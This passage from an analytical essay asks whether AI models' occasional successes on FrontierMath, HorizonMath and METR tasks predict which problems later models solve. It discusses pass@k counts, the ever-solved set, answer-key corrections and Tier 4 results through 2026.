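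Worked solutions from a stronger model supply the missing step. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, selected 20 problems: ten that a model first solved after just over 32 attempts, and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems, then trained it with ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because Yue and colleagues had also found that learning from a stronger model's solutions expands what a model can solve.

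Without such help, a model can improve on a problem it always fails only by training on other problems. *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) identifies nearby problems of medium difficulty as the source of this indirect progress. Model A's test contains none, since the model always solves five items and never solves the rest. A developer would have to find or write items between the two groups in difficulty, and Kordi and colleagues' experiments suggest that these would have to be close to the unsolved ones. Model B already has a training signal on every item. Model C has one on ten items but would need the same outside help as Model A for the other 90.

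## Whether occasional successes pointed to what later models solved

Training experiments usually change one thing at a time, but a new generation of models differs from the last in data, size, training and tools. The direct way to test whether rare successes predict what later models can solve is to record which items current models have solved and compare them with the items their successors solve. FrontierMath suits this test because its answers are typically large integers or complicated symbolic numbers, which a model is very unlikely to guess even in many attempts.

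### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

In October 2025, Greg Burnham made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 and published the counts in Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*.

| Runs | Problems solved at least once | Share of the test | Gain from doubling the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 29% | |
| 2 | 101 | 35% | 5.4 points |
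| 4 | 114 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 123 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 130 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 134 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Each doubling of the number of runs added about one point less than the one before. If that continued, going to 64 runs would add another half a point and further runs almost nothing, so Burnham guessed that GPT-5 would level off below 50 per cent. He could not rule out that the score would keep rising very slowly without a limit.

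The first two rows imply an intraclass correlation of about 0.73, which is towards the per-item end of the range. A beta distribution with the same average and correlation predicts 52 per cent after 32 runs, but the actual figure was 46. The distribution has too many items with a low but appreciable p, as it did for Nguyen's coding agent.

Burnham also drew ten problems at random from those that no model had ever solved and gave GPT-5 100 more attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 would have solved many of the unsolved problems if given another 100 attempts at each, but ten is a small sample. If it would have solved 30 of the 125, a random sample of ten would still include none of those 30 about 6 per cent of the time.

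Even after 132 failures, a problem may not be far out of reach. Burnham describes a solution with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model's chance of success per attempt, p, is then about 0.1 per cent, and it would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success. He would still count such a problem as within reach. Halving the failure rate per step twice, from 50 to 12.5 per cent, would raise p to 26 per cent.

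### The ever-solved set

Burnham then pooled the GPT-5 runs with 95 other runs that Epoch AI had on file, from several developers' models. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems (57 per cent) at least once. These 165 problems are the *ever-solved set*.

Different models mostly solved the same problems. Burnham sorted the runs into six groups, and 140 of the 165 problems had a success in at least two of them. The 32 runs of GPT-5 contributed only one problem that no other group had solved. ChatGPT Agent contributed 14, probably because it was the only system in the pool that could search the web. Whether a problem is ever solved therefore depends on the models' tools as well as their mathematical ability.

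To estimate how far the set could grow with more attempts by the same models, Burnham added 7 points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and 6 points for everything else. He assumed these gains would not overlap, which gave a cap of 70 per cent.

He cared about the set because he thought that if current models can find the right ideas for a problem at all, later models are more likely to solve it reliably. This applies the first premise of the argument for rapid improvement to single problems, and it concerns which problems models will solve first. Problems without a success may still be solved later, and the 70 per cent cap applied only to the 2025 models.

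Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70 per cent in the first half of 2026. Burnham proposed checking, once one did, how much of the gain came from the 165 problems and how much from the other 125. Gains on the 165 would mean that models had become more reliable, while gains on the rest would mean that they could do something new.

### Tiers 1 to 3 after October 2025

Scores on the original version of the test rose but did not pass 57 per cent. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50 per cent in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 52.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 Pro, or 152 problems. That is fewer than the 165 problems that had been solved at least once, so the whole rise from 29 per cent could have come from solving those problems more reliably. The totals do not show which problems each model solved, so they cannot confirm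 this explanation.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version came out in June. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) records that Epoch AI revised 135 of the 350 problems in all four tiers and removed 12. Together these make up 42 per cent of the test, compared with the 10 per cent that Burnham had allowed for errors.

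A fatal error in a problem usually means that a correct solution counts as a failure. According to the list of changes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public problem had a mistake in its wording, and several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

This may explain Burnham's plateau. If a third of the 290 problems were impossible to answer as marked, about 193 were possible, and models had solved 165 of those by October 2025. On this rough estimate, more than three-quarters of the unsolved problems were faulty, including perhaps seven or eight of the ten that Burnham retried. No model could then have scored much above 67 per cent, which is close to his estimated cap.

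The corrected scores cannot complete the check for these tiers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removals, which leaves 285 private problems. At least 162 of those did not change, but models had solved 165 problems by October 2025, which could include all the unchanged ones. So even a model with a perfect score on the new version might not have solved any unchanged problem that no model had solved before.

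### Which Tier 4 problems fell first

Tier 4 allows a better check, because Epoch AI and one developer published how many of a new system's successes were on problems that earlier systems had solved. In October 2025, after GPT-5 Pro's two runs, Epoch AI counted nine of the 48 private problems that had been solved at least once. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that the number had reached 13 by January 2026, and that GPT-5.2 Pro then solved 11 of those and four others.

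GPT-5.4 Pro followed in March, solving 18 problems, including one that no earlier system had solved. A system of cooperating agents that runs on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came next, in May. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that it solved 23 problems, including three that were unsolved by earlier systems, but missed two that earlier systems had solved. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, so the developers never saw the problems.

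| System | Solved, of problems with an earlier success | Solved, of problems without one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, January 2026 | 11 of 13 | 4 of 35 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 17 of 18 | 1 of 30 |
| AI co-mathematician, May 2026 | 20 of 22 | 3 of 26 |

(The figures for GPT-5.4 Pro follow from its total and from Epoch AI's count of 20 problems ever solved after that round of tests, two of them new.)

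Each system solved at least 85 per cent of the problems with an earlier success and at most 12 per cent of the others. If GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 successes had been spread at random over the 48 problems, about four would be expected among the 13 with an earlier success. The chance of 11 or more would be about four in a million.

Faulty problems exaggerate the contrast, since most of them would be in the right-hand column. Epoch AI later corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed 7. In the most extreme case, where all 19 were in that column and impossible to solve as marked, GPT-5.2 Pro would have solved 4 of the 16 sound problems there, GPT-5.4 Pro 1 of 11, and the AI co-mathematician 3 of 7. The solve rate would still be much higher for problems with an earlier success, though for the AI co-mathematician the gap is 91 to 43 per cent, and the lower figure is based on only seven problems.

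A more serious limitation of the table is that an earlier success was not necessarily rare. Burnham's argument concerns problems that a model solves once in many attempts, but GPT-5 Pro solved four problems in both of its runs, and it would not be surprising if its successors solved them too.

Ten extra runs of GPT-5.4 give some evidence about problems that a model solves only some of the time. OpenAI lists 27.1 per cent for a GPT-5.4 run on Tier 4, which is 13 problems, while Epoch AI found that ten runs at the highest reasoning effort solved 18 at least once. GPT-5.4 therefore solved about five problems only occasionally. A single run of GPT-5.4 Pro, the version that uses more computation, also solved 18. Only 20 problems had ever been solved by any model, so GPT-5.4 Pro missed at most two of the 18 that GPT-5.4 solved across ten runs, and it must have solved at least three of the five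 or so occasional ones. This is a small sample from two versions of one model, but it fits what Burnham expected.

Later models were much more likely to solve a problem that had an earlier success, but most of the improvement in the record came from problems without one. Before January, the best system had solved nine problems, all among the 13 that had been solved at least once. Those 13 could therefore add at most four to the record. By May the record had risen by 14, so at least ten of the additional problems came from outside that set.

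### What became of the problems with no success

In October 2025, 39 of the 48 Tier 4 problems had defeated every model. From one system to the next, that record of failure was a good predictor, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved only 4 of the 35 problems still unsolved in January. Over a longer period it was a poor one. By May 2026, systems had solved 25 problems, so 16 of the 39 had fallen in seven months. (Epoch AI had repaired two faulty problems in January, which could account for two of the 16.)

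Models solved the rest over the summer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems and reports scores on the 41 that are not public. GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of these (97.6 per cent) in a run that began on 30 August. Models had solved at most nine of those 40 by October 2025, so at least 31 were still unsolved then. A month after Astra's run began, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 41, according to Epoch AI's published data.

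Corrections explain some of the 31, but not most of them. Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in this tier, so even if all 12 were among the new successes, Astra solved at least 19 unchanged problems that had defeated every model eleven months earlier. (The regrading in January credited GPT-5 Pro with one more problem. If that answer dates from October, each of these bounds falls by one.)

Comparing models on the corrected set avoids the difficulty. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5 Pro on that set in June, it solved 8 of the 41 problems. Astra, released eleven months after GPT-5 Pro, solved 32 more. The two curves that fit GPT-5 Pro's original runs had implied that 100 such runs would solve 9 or 18 of the 48 problems at least once. If either curve was right, GPT-5 Pro would have failed in all 100 runs on most of the problems that Astra later solved.

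OpenAI's access to part of the benchmark does not plausibly explain a jump this large. Anthropic has no such access, and its Claude Fable 5.1 solved 36 of the 41 problems, at least 27 of which no model had solved in October 2025. Earlier OpenAI models also did no better on the problems OpenAI could see. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI held back.

### Why a record of failure misled

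The corrections hardly changed GPT-5 Pro's result, which went from six of 48 problems to eight of 41. GPT-5.5, a stronger model, gained far more. OpenAI lists it at 35.4 per cent on the original Tier 4, or 17 problems, and Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) gives it 72.5 per cent on the corrected one, or 29 to 30 problems. The difference is about as large as the number of problems that Epoch AI corrected. GPT-5.5 could apparently solve a dozen problems on which it had been scoring zero, so part of what looked like a barrier in the spring of 2026 came from wrong answer keys. This fits Anthropic's advice to suspect the task when a leading model fails it every time.

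Other failures came from the conditions of the test. GPT-5 scored 25 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 under Epoch AI's usual token limit and 29 per cent with a limit ten times as high. Luck probably accounts for part of that difference, because GPT-5 had exceeded the usual limit on only 3 per cent of problems. Epoch AI also marked Gemini 3 Pro wrong on three of the 48 Tier 4 problems because the connection to the model still failed after at least ten retries.

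Some problems with no earlier successes were solved because a system found another route. GPT-5.4 Pro solved its new problem after apparently finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The AI co-mathematician solved its three new problems without a new model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19 per cent by itself and 48 per cent inside a system that explored several approaches in parallel and reviewed the results, probably at a much higher cost.

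A consistent mistake can also keep p near zero on a problem that is otherwise within a model's ability. One author told Epoch AI that models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed to prove it when he met the problem in his own research, and he thought that trying to do so might have shown the models that the truth was subtler. The failures don't indicate how soon a model will stop making this mistake.

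### Other tests with results for each item

HorizonMath is a set of 113 mathematics problems, ten solved and 103 unsolved, whose proposed answers a program can check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Pro produced new results on three of the unsolved problems. The later GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced all three and added three more. If its six successes had been distributed at random among the unsolved problems, the chance that they would include the earlier three would have been about 1 in 9,000.

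That comparison makes the prediction look a little better than it was. The designers had sorted the unsolved problems by expected difficulty, and GPT-5.4 Pro's three were all in the easiest level, while the three additions were all in the next one, so the designers' ratings alone would have predicted much the same order. The earlier solutions might also have been in GPT-5.6 Sol's training data if they were public by then.

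Software tasks show a similar pattern. In Nguyen's study, the larger Gemma model solved every task the smaller one had solved, but only 6 of the other 21. Claude Opus 4.5 failed six public METR tasks at least some of the time. Opus 4.6 did well on all three that Opus 4.5 had sometimes solved and on two of the three it had never solved.

The next model therefore seems very likely to solve an item that an older model solved at least once, and may or may not solve the others. There is much less evidence that p predicts the order in which items become reliable, for example that an item solved on 20 per cent of attempts will become reliable before one solved on 2 per cent. The FrontierMath counts only distinguish problems with a success from problems without one, and six METR tasks are too few to rank.

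A newer test starts with no items solved by people or machines. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026 and each stated in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that every model attempts the same problems under the same budget. Earlier reports of AI solving open problems lacked this control, so nobody knows when models first became able to prove those results. With a fixed list, researchers can see the order in which problems are solved and whether other models soon solve a problem after one model does.

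The mathematicians' failures may be no better a guide than the models' failures were. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famously difficult open problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed.
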